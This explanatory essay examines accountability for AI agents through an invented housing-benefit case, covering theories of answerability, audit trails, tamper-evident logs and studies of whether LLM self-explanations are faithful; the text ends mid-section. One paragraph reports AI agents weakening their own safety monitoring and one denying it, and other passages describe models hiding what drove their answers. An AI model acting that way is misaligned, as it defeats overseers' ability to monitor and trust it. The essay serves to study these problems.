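# Procedural conditions for accountability between humans and AI systems

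## What it means to hold someone to account

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Most of the theory comes from the study of governments. It matters for artificial intelligence because organisations now hand decisions about people to AI agents, systems that take actions over several steps towards a goal. People wronged by these systems often cannot find out what happened or who could put it right. Whether anyone is held to account depends a good deal on procedure: what records survive, who will hear a complaint, and what that person or body can order.

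In an invented case, an AI agent working for a local council confuses two people on 3 March and stops the housing benefit of one of them, Dana, who had been getting 600 a month. The council got the agent from a supplier, and the agent runs on a model (the trained system that does the underlying work) belonging to a third organisation, the developer, which replaces that model on 1 April. Dana appeals and wins six months after her benefit stopped. By then she has missed 3,600 in payments and lost her flat.

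Who owes her an answer? The council put the agent to use, though perhaps nobody there ever opened her file. The supplier sold a product that mixed up two people. The developer may never have heard of the council, let alone of Dana. (Whether the AI system could itself be the one to answer is a separate question.)

### Bovens's definition

Most current discussion of accountability goes back to Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. He was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of "accountability deficits" without agreeing on what was missing. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wrote that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given arrangement counted as accountability.

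His definition did not settle what accountability means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of it. In work on AI, though, his definition is the usual starting point. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies relevant to accountability for applications of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and found that his was the dominant framing among those that define the term.

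Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and the forum it answers to. The actor owes the forum an explanation of what it did and a justification for doing it. The forum is entitled to question the actor and to decide whether its conduct was acceptable, and that verdict can have consequences for the actor.

The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, but it has to be someone in particular. If the council put out a press release regretting "errors in our automated systems", that would not count, because it would not answer anyone's question. Explaining a decision is also different from justifying it. "The agent matched two records" is an explanation, but the council would still have to say why a match was a reasonable basis for stopping someone's rent money.

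The forum does not have to be the actor's boss either. Courts judge ministers who do not work for them. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes the forum from the principal, the party that delegates the task, because in healthcare different organisations fill the two roles. In Dana's case too, the council is the principal on whose behalf the AI agent acts, and the appeal body is the forum. Dana might also be a forum. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes people who challenge AI systems as claiming that standing when they demand explanations and remedies from the organisations responsible. But making the claim does not give them that standing, and the organisation may refuse.

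Scholars have argued most about the last part, the consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who want more, since an actor with nothing at stake is only volunteering information. He requires only that consequences be possible, so an appeal body that hears a good explanation and imposes nothing has still held the council to account. He also avoids the word "sanction", because many ombudsmen cannot impose one and are still very effective at getting people redress. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) notes that the political scientist Staffan Lindberg takes a narrower view, in which the only sanction that belongs to accountability is the one for failing to answer properly. On that view, penalising the council for stonewalling is accountability, but penalising it for the mix-up is not. This seems too narrow for Dana, whose complaint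 is about the mix-up.

In practice the relationship has three phases. In the information phase the actor gives its account, as when the council tells the appeal body what the agent did and what data it used. In the debate phase the forum tests that account, asks for more information, and hears the actor's defence. In the judgment phase the forum decides whether the conduct was acceptable and what should follow.

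Kun finds all three in clause 61 of Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that constrained the king of England. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king or his chief justice and demand immediate redress, and if the king neither explained himself nor put the matter right, the barons could use force. Kun observes that discussions of AI tend to focus on the request for information and the response, and often leave out the debate. This omission matters because Dana might learn from a log that the agent matched two records, but would need to ask questions to find out whether the council had asked anyone to check a match before the money stopped. Kun's own scheme lets the forum return from judgment to further debate or new requests for data. It also adds a step after the sanction in which someone changes the AI, because Kun sees better conduct later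 as the purpose of the process.

This does not settle which of the three organisations should answer to the appeal body. Scholars call this the problem of many hands, because outsiders can rarely work out who contributed what to a decision. Bovens lists four options for a forum: it can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the official at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to their part. Legal and administrative forums often choose the organisation, which spares them from identifying individuals. In Dana's case, that suggests holding the council to account.

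But here the people involved work for different organisations. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe systems that several actors, linked by flows of data, produce and run together. They warn that an "accountability horizon" limits what is visible along the chain. The council may truly be unable to say why the agent mistook Dana for somebody else.

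An actor can also be thoroughly accountable to one party and not at all to another. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) borrows the example of the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the supplier might send the council a performance report every month, as their contract requires, but Dana gets nothing from it.

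### Responsibility, liability, transparency and explainability

Four neighbouring words often stand in for accountability, and each leaves out something Dana needs.

A person can be responsible for something without being accountable to anyone for it. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and eventually marry. The passenger is in some sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody can demand an account of it. Whether someone can be accountable without being responsible is disputed. Some philosophers hold that responsibility must come first. But Helen Nissenbaum, whose work on computing and accountability Lechterman discusses, thinks a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. The council is in much the same position. The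 distinction is a fine one even for specialists. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens listed Dutch among the languages that do not distinguish the two ideas, but in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (2007) he pointed out that Dutch has a separate word for each.

Liability is a debt to someone who has suffered harm, and an organisation can pay it without anyone explaining what happened. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes how the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself in June 1996, after a software routine needed only on the ground crashed 37 seconds into the flight on a number too large for its format. The direct losses were about $370 million, and the European Space Agency was plainly liable for them. Yet the inquiry spread the blame across programmers, designers, testers and managers, and no person or team answered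 directly for the failure. Dana could likewise end up with 3,600 in her account and no idea what went wrong.

Transparency means that people can see how something works. Bovens considers it a prerequisite for accountability but not accountability itself, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will look. Kroll gives the example of a lottery. The rule is simple, since every ticket has the same chance, but an operator who runs the draw on a computer can run it a million times in private and publish the result they like best. Entrants need a way to detect this and someone to raise it with.

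Governments can make the same substitution on a larger scale. Suppose the council kept a register of its AI systems, naming the official in charge of each. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) calls this "procedural visibility", as opposed to "public contestability", which exists only where an affected person can learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge it and see it corrected. The register would help the council supervise its own officials, but Dana could not use it to challenge a decision.

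Explainability is narrower still, and concerns whether people can understand why a system produced a particular output. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) treats it as a supply of information that decision subjects, the people a decision is about, can use to contest the result. That information is useful, but accountability requires less of it than one might expect. Kroll points out that nobody demands an account of the neurons firing in a civil servant's head, and that such an account would be meaningless. Bureaucracies give reasons at a level people can use. Conversely, Dana might receive a flawless technical explanation of the false match and find that no one has to listen to her reply.

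### What makes a condition procedural

Here, a condition is procedural if it concerns how someone demands an answer and how the other party gives it, rather than the standard that the conduct must meet. Rules about who may appeal, by when, before whom and with access to which records are procedural, but a rule about how much rent the council ought to cover is not. (Bovens uses "procedural accountability" differently, for cases where the actor must explain the procedure it followed.) *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice, which holds that people's acceptance of a decision depends on whether they had a voice, whether the authority was neutral and respectful, and whether its explanation made sense to them. This illustrates the distinction, because a council could do all of this and still turn down a claim.

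Procedures can enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Lechterman argues that officials who loyally carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, highly accountable, because they report to superiors who judge them and can punish them. On this view, accountability checks conduct against standards people have already settled, and no theory of accountability can determine what those standards should be.

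Kroll is more hopeful about procedure. People who cannot agree on what fairness requires may still agree on how to weigh individual cases, and a reviewing body can build up a policy after the fact by separating acceptable conduct from unacceptable. Many rules do develop this way. But the body needs some sense of right and wrong to judge its first case, and the procedure does not provide one, so Lechterman's point seems to hold. Lechterman also grants that accounts help to expose problems and refine standards even while people argue over the norms, and that nobody needs a complete theory of justice to object to obvious harms.

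The harm to Dana is obvious, since no one defends stopping one person's benefit based on another person's records. If the agent had identified her correctly but applied a cruel eligibility rule, even the best appeal system might only have confirmed the decision.

### The four conditions

Dana's appeal would have needed traceability, contestability, reparability and continuity. Traceability means that an outcome can be linked back to the acts, system states and people that produced it. Without it, she could not show that the money stopped because of a mix-up. Contestability means that a decision can be challenged before someone able to change it. Without it, she would have nowhere to take her evidence, even if she had proof. Reparability means that a wrong can be corrected, its effects made up for and a repeat prevented. Without it, she could win her case but remain homeless and out of pocket,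 and the agent could do the same to the next claimant. Continuity means that the system, the records and the answering party persist from the act until the matter closes. Without it, there might be nothing left to examine and no one to question by the time of her hearing.

No established theory groups these four together, and people who care about one do not always care about the others or agree on which should come first. Traceability belongs to systems engineering. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines it as the degree to which a relationship can be established between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. This definition has little to do with something like a benefits appeal. Contestability comes from law and from research on how people challenge decisions. Reparability appears in work on public services, where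 Cranefield and Oren report that Gibbons distinguishes four remedies: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, compensating the victim, and guaranteeing that the error will not happen again.

Less has been written about continuity by name than about the other conditions, but parts of it are discussed under other topics. Kroll insists that records must keep their integrity from their creation until someone reviews them. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that providers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) keep altering systems after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Dana's developer waited 29 days, and it had replaced the model behind the decision five months before she won her appeal.

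## Whether an AI system can answer for what it did

If nobody at the council opened Dana's file before her money stopped, it would be natural to ask the AI agent why. An agent built on a language model will reply fluently. Whether that reply answers for the decision depends on what answering for a decision requires, which moral philosophers have argued about for decades, and on whether the reply is true, which researchers can test.

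### What answering involves

Philosophers often use "accountability" for something narrower than Bovens's relationship between an actor and a forum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes how, in 1996, Gary Watson distinguished two ways of being responsible. An act is attributable to a person when it comes from their values and so reveals something about their moral character. The person is accountable for it when others may also demand better conduct and treat them adversely for falling short. Watson thought accountability raised questions of fairness that attributability did not, because adverse treatment can hurt. A man whose brutal childhood gave him little chance to learn respect for others may still be cruel, but it might be unfair to blame him fully.

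David Shoemaker added a third notion, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). People are answerable for an act when others can ask for and assess the reasons they took to justify it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgment, and accountability their regard for other people. On this scheme, someone can be responsible in one sense but not another, so an AI system might be responsible in only some of these senses.

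Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, argues that all moral responsibility is answerability. In Shoemaker's example of answerability, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary although she keeps hinting at something else, and she is disappointed in him. In his example of accountability, George has had several affairs, and Martha swings a golf club at him. Smith sees the same kind of responsibility in both cases, because George's conduct in each reflects his view of what matters, and the affairs are simply worse. Smith points out that nothing about George would have changed if Martha had lost her temper over the carnations.

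Both tie answerability to judgments about reasons. In Smith's example, someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can be asking for a cause but cannot sensibly be asking for a justification, because nobody's height reflects their view of what there is reason to do.

If the agent replies to the appeal body that the name and date of birth on two files matched, that may explain the output in the way that a family history explains someone's height. To answer for the decision, the agent would need to have taken the match as a good enough reason, and be able to defend that view or drop it when the appeal body objects that two people can share both. A language model can certainly generate a defence, or a handsome apology. But it might then stop the next claimant's benefit on the same grounds, which would suggest that the apology had nothing to do with whatever governs its decisions. (Forgetting is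 no excuse on Smith's account. People can owe a justification for something they did without thinking, so long as there were reasons behind it that it is fair to expect them to defend.)

A demand for reasons also has to come from somebody entitled to make it. Stephen Darwall's *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) illustrates this with a man standing on a woman's foot. She could get him to notice her pain and feel sorry for her, which would give him the same reason to relieve it as anyone else who could help. Or she could tell him to get off, which gives him a reason that exists only because she has the authority to demand it. If he accepts the demand, he must also accept that she may complain if he doesn't move.

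Darwall then imagines someone who takes care never to step on anyone's feet but denies owing this to anybody. He is accountable to no one, even though he follows the rule perfectly. A reliable AI system could be like that. The supplier might train the agent never to stop a payment on a single match, and the agent might never do so again, even if nothing in it corresponds to accepting Dana's right to insist.

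Darwall added, in an interview with Marshall titled *from the second person*, that a victim's standing differs from everyone else's because only the victim can sue for compensation, and she can forgive in a way that others cannot. Dana's neighbours can object to what the council did, but they cannot accept its apology on her behalf. Standing alone is not enough, however. Watson argued that a demand presupposes a listener who can understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is why blame loses its point when the person blamed has little moral understanding.

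### People and organisations only

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, give the actor's role only to people and organisations. In their account, someone delegates a task to an actor, which then owes a justification of how it carried the task out. They set three conditions for this. Authority recognition means that those who delegate grant the actor authority to serve their interests, and that the actor recognises the forum's right to judge how well it did. Without authority recognition, any account the actor gives is voluntary. Interrogation means that the actor is exposed to outside scrutiny, because answering only to itself would not make it accountable. Limitation of power means that the forum can monitor the actor and evaluate the results, so that the actor cannot use its delegated power however it likes.

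When the paper applies this to AI, the parties who answer include designers, developers, managers, firms, and even policy-makers and shareholders. Its example is a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications. If the data was discriminatory, the bank owes the customer an explanation and possibly a fresh decision. The paper does talk about making AI systems accountable, but it means building them with clear goals and a clear division of roles and responsibilities.

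The council's agent meets some of these conditions easily, because officials can question it, watch it and switch it off, but it seems to lack authority recognition. Novelli and colleagues describe the actor as accepting praise or blame for what it does with its powers, and it is hard to see what accepting either would mean for the agent. *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Coeckelbergh, 2021) draws on a related idea from the legal philosopher Duff, who holds that a defendant answering a criminal charge must be able to engage with reasons. Coeckelbergh observes that when an autopilot causes an outcome, people look for a human to hold responsible, though he grants that this assumes AI cannot be morally responsible.

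The three conditions never mention human beings, and companies already satisfy them. A company has no feelings and no single mind, yet a court can question it. If a company can recognise a court's authority by following the right procedures, it is not obvious why software could not. The best reply is probably that a company recognises authority through people. Its directors can turn up, concede a point, change a policy and pay compensation from the company's own money. The council's agent can do none of this on its own account, and could not unless the law gave it something to own and lose. Excluding present systems therefore seems right, but because of their circumstances rather than the definition of accountability.

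Keeping the role for people and organisations also has a drawback. Novelli and colleagues accept that opaque systems can leave nobody accountable. For accidents caused by a system's autonomous behaviour rather than its programmers' inputs, they mention sharing liability among developers or relying on insurance. Either might get Dana her 3,600 without giving her anyone to question. Whether such gaps in accountability are ever unavoidable is disputed.

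### Software that gives accounts

Cranefield and Oren, who work on systems of interacting software agents, propose that these agents take part in accountability themselves. An agent could give accounts, demand them from humans or other artificial agents, and use the process to improve how it works.

In one hypothetical example, drones and ground robots from several countries respond to an earthquake under a human operator. Some map the area or carry supplies, while others clear debris or rescue casualties. A supply robot takes another route to avoid blocking a rescue robot in the zone ahead, which adds an hour. There it meets a hazard missing from the map. Clearing it takes several more hours, and meanwhile the condition of the wounded gets much worse.

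The operator asks for an account, and the supply robot provides its route plan. The operator asks why it did not go directly, and it replies that the rescue robot was in the way. The operator checks this with the rescue robot, which was on a high-priority mission, and accepts the explanation. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a special mapping flight. Its rule allowed one only for missions above priority 5 when the map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator lowers the age limit to one hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. A large delivery drone takes the supplies to the wounded.

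The next day a drone crashes in the cold, and the operator's supervisor learns that its battery check ignored temperature, probably because it came from a warm country. A few days later several mapping drones stop working because of the postponed maintenance. This time the supervisor blames the operator for not consulting a technician and makes doing so mandatory.

The story makes a good case for software that can give accounts of its actions, since the rule behind the delay came out only under questioning. It makes a weaker case for software that demands accounts, since only humans demand or judge them here. The robots' replies are also unusually easy to trust, because the limit on mapping flights is an explicit rule and the robot reports the rule it actually followed. The council's agent, by contrast, runs on a trained model, and there may be no written rule for when two records belong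 to the same person.

Cranefield and Oren propose that an agent prepare for questions by recording the state of the world at each decision, the options it considered, the justification for its choice and the results. The full record would overwhelm a human forum, so the agent would have to select what to include in a shorter account. Cranefield and Oren leave open how it should do this.

They expect accountability to improve software partly because a rational agent will work harder on goals it must account for, to avoid sanctions. But the council's agent has no income, reputation or liberty to lose, so sanctions give it no such incentive. When the developer replaced its model on 1 April, that was an upgrade, and calling it a punishment would not have made it one. Designers could build in a penalty, for instance by deducting points from a score that the system works to maximise. That might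 well change its behaviour, but only because the designers chose that score, and they could change it back tomorrow. Darwall would also object that a legitimate sanction is a way for someone with authority to hold another party to a demand, and that it appeals to a duty to comply as well as to the wish to avoid harm.

Little in the earthquake story depends on sanctions, though. The operator and the supervisor respond with new rules, better battery data and an extra delivery, all of which would work even if the robots had no stake in anything. Cranefield and Oren cite Fox's distinction between soft accountability, in which someone can demand answers, and hard accountability, in which they can also impose sanctions or compensation. Software of this kind might give Dana soft accountability, but she would still need the council for hard accountability.

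### Inspecting and reprogramming computers

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley disputes a popular image, apparently from an old IBM presentation, that says "A computer can never be held accountable." Masley thinks computers are easier to hold accountable than people. The point of holding people to account is to improve behaviour and reduce harm, and social punishment is a clumsy way to achieve this. Companies can monitor their computers far more closely than anyone could decently monitor a person. They can also rewrite a faulty program, whereas performing neurosurgery on an employee who keeps giving wrong answers would be monstrous.

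One of Masley's examples is a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley estimates that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals in the same distance. Many drivers leave before anyone can read the number plate. Waymo paints its name on its cars, and bad publicity gives it a strong reason to improve them.

The philosopher Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where punishment or reward would work. On this view, the worry that a penalty may not hurt an AI system would no longer apply. One reader commented under Masley's post that whether a penalty hurts matters only to someone who values punishment for its own sake, and that training already changes an AI system's behaviour.

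But controlling something is different from holding it to account. In his 1962 essay on resentment, P. F. Strawson described an "objective attitude" that people take towards those they do not hold responsible, such as small children, whom they treat as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Masley's neurosurgery is an extreme case. On Strawson's view, then, reprogramming is an alternative to holding someone responsible. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace objects to theories like Schlick's on similar grounds, because people blame whoever did wrong for a past act, whereas a policy of improving behaviour can be aimed at anyone it might influence.

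If the supplier had fixed the agent on 4 March, the next claimant would have been safer, but Dana would still have had no money and nobody to answer her. The supplier could even have made the fix without telling her. In the Waymo example, too, Waymo gets the complaints and loses the money, so the example supports Novelli and colleagues at least as well as it supports Masley. Masley does add that nobody should use computers to avoid accountability. The argument does establish that machines can be easier to correct than people, if engineers can find the fault. Another reader doubted that they could, and predicted that an AI system's account of a decision would be a plausible story with no connection to the computation behind it.

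### Whether to believe an AI system's account of itself

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds reasonable to people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. This is a problem for a forum, which sees only whether the explanation is plausible.

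One common test is to plant a hint in a question; a model that follows the hint should mention it in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had driven their answers. For some types of hint, their reasoning was faithful only 25% of the time.

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before their final answer, and this text can be much more informative than the answer the user sees. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its intermediate texts and in none of its answers. For Step-3.5-Flash, the figures were 97.8% and 3.0%. If the council's agent behaved this way, the appeal body would learn far more from the agent's intermediate text than from its replies. However, acknowledgements are hard to count. When an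 AI judge scored the reasoning in this study, overall faithfulness was 69.7%, but a method combining text patterns with a second model gave 82.6%.

People can also check a model's stated reason by acting on it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions with a short profile of each option, then asked what was missing from an option they had rejected. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to pick a film by when its director died. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall* and said the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010 and asked again, the model switched to that film. It did not switch when an irrelevant sentence of similar length was added in the same place.

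The overall results were less clear. With three models and four options, the named fact alone moved the choice about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence alone (confidence interval 1.5 to 8.3). The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six options. In the six-option version, an irrelevant sentence had more effect on the option the model had criticised than on one it had not mentioned, so some of the movement had nothing to do with the stated reason. In a pilot on 40 questions, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. An appeal body could catch this sort of error without any theory of how models work, for example by checking the file when an agent says it stopped a benefit because a document was missing.

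The best evidence in favour of these explanations comes from a test of whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took 18 models, some of them among the strongest then available, and asked them for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's judgment on a similar case, once with its explanation of the original judgment and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

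gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain would be a 30% reduction in errors (0.09 ÷ 0.30). Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Explanations by other models that had reached the same judgment helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of itself draws on something an outsider lacks.

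But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A forum that had heard only the first explanation would have believed in a principle that did not govern the model's choices. The questions were also short, with a handful of facts each, and the error rates might be quite different for an agent that had worked through a benefits file over many steps.

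It is unclear whether better models will solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own prediction, then checked whether the prediction changed. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in one family of open models but no clear trend among commercial models. The two studies measure different abilities, and knowing which edit would change a decision may be easier than stating the principle behind it.

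*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain a decision may alter the process the explanation is meant to reveal, and that the same model can produce different outputs from one run to the next. A single reply is therefore weak evidence, and an appeal body relying on the agent's account would do better to ask several times.

People's accounts of their own reasons are not entirely reliable either. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work, which suggests that people often construct justifications for their moral judgments after the fact. But forums have never had to rely on an official's word alone, because they can check it against letters, files and other witnesses.

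They will need to do the same with AI agents. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) added that this happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe. Whatever produced the denial, nobody could have known it was false from the agent's word alone. If the council's agent said it had never matched Dana's file with anyone else's, the appeal body would need the records to check.

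## Traceability: linking an act to its causes and to a responsible person

Records can help Dana only if they connect her missing money both to what the AI agent did on 3 March and to a person or organisation that the appeal body can question about it. She could easily have one connection without the other. The council's name is on her letter, but perhaps nobody there can explain how the agent came to stop her benefit. A fraud victim, by contrast, may have a complete recording of what an AI agent did but not know whose agent it was.

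*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) separates the link between an action and an AI agent from the link between the agent and the principal behind it. A legal proceeding then has to join the two.

### What an audit trail has to hold

An audit trail is a chronological record of what a system did and what people decided about it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that does not suit their income. When the customer complains, the bank needs to find out which version of the model was in use that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anybody made emergency changes afterwards. In many organisations this information is spread across experiment trackers,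 configuration files and email threads, or may not have been kept at all.

An AI agent needs a fuller record than a chatbot because it acts as well as answering. Each entry should hold the inputs the agent received, the model version, the instructions in force, any human approval, and the agent's tool calls (its requests to other software, such as a database or a payment system) with their results. An entry like this one, invented along with the rest of the case, would expose the error:

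| Field | Entry 88,412 |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 02:14:07 |
| Decision | Stop Dana's housing benefit, 600 a month |
| Principal | The council; responsible official, head of benefits |
| System | Supplier's benefits agent, release 2.3, on the developer's model, version of 9 January |
| Instructions | Rule 14: stop benefit when a claimant starts full-time work. Head of benefits approved this rule on 12 January |
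| Inputs | File A, Dana's claim: name, date of birth, tax number ending 31C. File B, a payroll record: same name, same date of birth, tax number ending 78A |
| Tool calls | Searched payroll records by name and date of birth; one result, file B. Ordered payment system to stop Dana's benefit; order accepted |
| Human approval | None. Head of benefits waived the check on matched records on 20 February |

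The tax numbers differ, so file B belongs to somebody else, and nobody needs to understand the model to see this. The agent searched only by name and date of birth, so it never compared the tax numbers. They are in the log because it records what the agent received as well as what it concluded. If the entry had read only "employment match confirmed, payment stopped", Dana could not have told from it whether the decision was correct.

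The last line may matter to her just as much. Ojewale and colleagues want the audit trail to include approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, alongside the technical data. The waiver of 20 February shows that the council stopped checking matches two weeks before this one went wrong, and it identifies a person the appeal body can ask why.

A recorded approval would also need scrutiny. In another hypothetical example from Ojewale and colleagues, software drafts doctors' notes after each visit and seems to be leaving out follow-up appointments. The doctors have approved every note, so the hospital needs to know how often they accepted the draft with hardly any changes. If a council official had approved the stop to Dana's benefit, the appeal body would want to know whether file B was on the official's screen and how long they spent looking at it.

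No single organisation could write the whole entry. The council has the waiver, the supplier designed the search, and the developer can say which model was running, although how reliable its version label is depends on continuity. Ojewale and colleagues propose that organisations use shared identifiers so investigators can follow a decision from one company's records into another's. This works only if each company agrees to keep compatible records and open them to investigators. The council would probably have to require this in its contract before anything went wrong.

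### How a log can reveal tampering

Once Dana complains, somebody at the council might be tempted to alter entry 88,412 to make it look better. A log is tamper-evident if changes to it can be detected later, even if it doesn't prevent them.

The usual method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, which works as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the fingerprint of the first. Writing H for the hash function, the log calculates

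fingerprint of entry n = H(text of entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)

In practice it works like this:

1. The logging software writes entry 88,412 and attaches the fingerprint of entry 88,411.
2. It runs the hash function over both together to get the fingerprint of entry 88,412.
3. It attaches that fingerprint to entry 88,413, and carries on in the same way.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the council, such as an auditor, who stores it with the time.
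5. To check the log, the auditor recalculates every fingerprint from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

Suppose somebody changes "None" under human approval in entry 88,412 to "Approved by caseworker". The entry's fingerprint would no longer match the one attached to entry 88,413. They could make the log consistent again by recalculating 88,413 and every entry after it, which might take a computer a few seconds, but the new fingerprints would differ from the ones the auditor has been storing since March. Without that outside copy, the chain would give little protection against the people who run the log, whom Dana has most reason to worry about.

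The method has some gaps. Anyone can rewrite the entries made since the last fingerprint went to the auditor. If the software never logged an action, the chain will still be unbroken, although numbered orders in another system, such as the payment system, could reveal the omission. And if an entry was false when it was logged, the hash chain will preserve it unchanged.

### Records of the whole decision process

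Entry 88,412 contains very little about how the developer's model works, and Cobbe, Lee and Singh would probably approve of that. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) argues that research on accountability has concentrated too heavily on explaining models, when problems often start elsewhere, such as in what an organisation uses a model for or what its designers assumed. The paper instead proposes "reviewability", which means keeping records that let a reviewer examine the whole process, from commissioning the system and choosing its training data to individual decisions, their effects and any later investigation.

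The idea comes from English administrative law, where courts review how public bodies reach decisions. They treat a decision as a process that starts well before anyone decides and continues into the consequences. In Dana's case the model may have worked perfectly, since it received one search result and applied rule 14 to it. The errors were in the waiver and in a search that ignored tax numbers, and no explanation of the model would have revealed either.

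Cobbe and colleagues also object that explaining models leaves people like Dana to understand and challenge the technology themselves, when most people care more about what a system is for and what it does to them. Information is often missing because nobody thought to record it, a problem they call "unwitting opacity". They suspect that the emphasis on models encourages it.

Kroll reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. Engineers can check in advance that a system follows a rule, or they can keep records and audit it afterwards. Checking in advance works well for a requirement like the weight a bridge must hold, but much less well when people disagree about the rule or have to interpret it. With machine learning, there may be no written rule to check, because the system has extracted one from its training data. Engineers then have to rely more on records of what happened.

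Records also have to go back further than the failure. A flight record from Ariane 5 could show the software crashing, but not why the ground routine was still running. Engineers had left it on in case of a brief delay to the launch, and the inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed or understood that choice. Kroll also warns that people can blame one convenient part of a system. After accidents with autonomous systems, people often cite "human error" even when the human had little control. If a caseworker had clicked "approve" on 400 matches that night, a log that recorded only the clicks would make the caseworker look like the cause.

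A record of everything is too long for anyone to read. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish organisations that overwhelm a reviewer with material on purpose from those that do it by accident, because they never considered what the reviewer needed. The council could give Dana 40,000 pages of logs, and she might never find entry 88,412. Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping the information relevant to each likely forum, in a form that forum can use. But somebody has to choose what is relevant before anyone knows what will go wrong, and they might have left out tax numbers. It seems safer to record broadly and then prepare a selection for each forum, provided that the forum can ask for the rest.

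The holder of the records may also refuse to share them. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and contained protected intellectual property. Dana's supplier might say the same about its search.

### Where the trail runs out inside X

An audit of the social media platform X shows how much can be missing even after a company publishes its code. X released large parts of the software that chooses which posts people see, first in 2023 and again, with major changes, in 2025. X said the 2023 release would let outsiders work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably be shown. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far the published code supports this claim.

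The code is about 615,000 lines long, so they used what they call a backwards walk. They started from the finished timeline on a user's screen and followed each decision back through the code to whatever produced it. At each step they checked that the live system could reach that code. They stopped when they found the origin of a decision or reached something X had not released.

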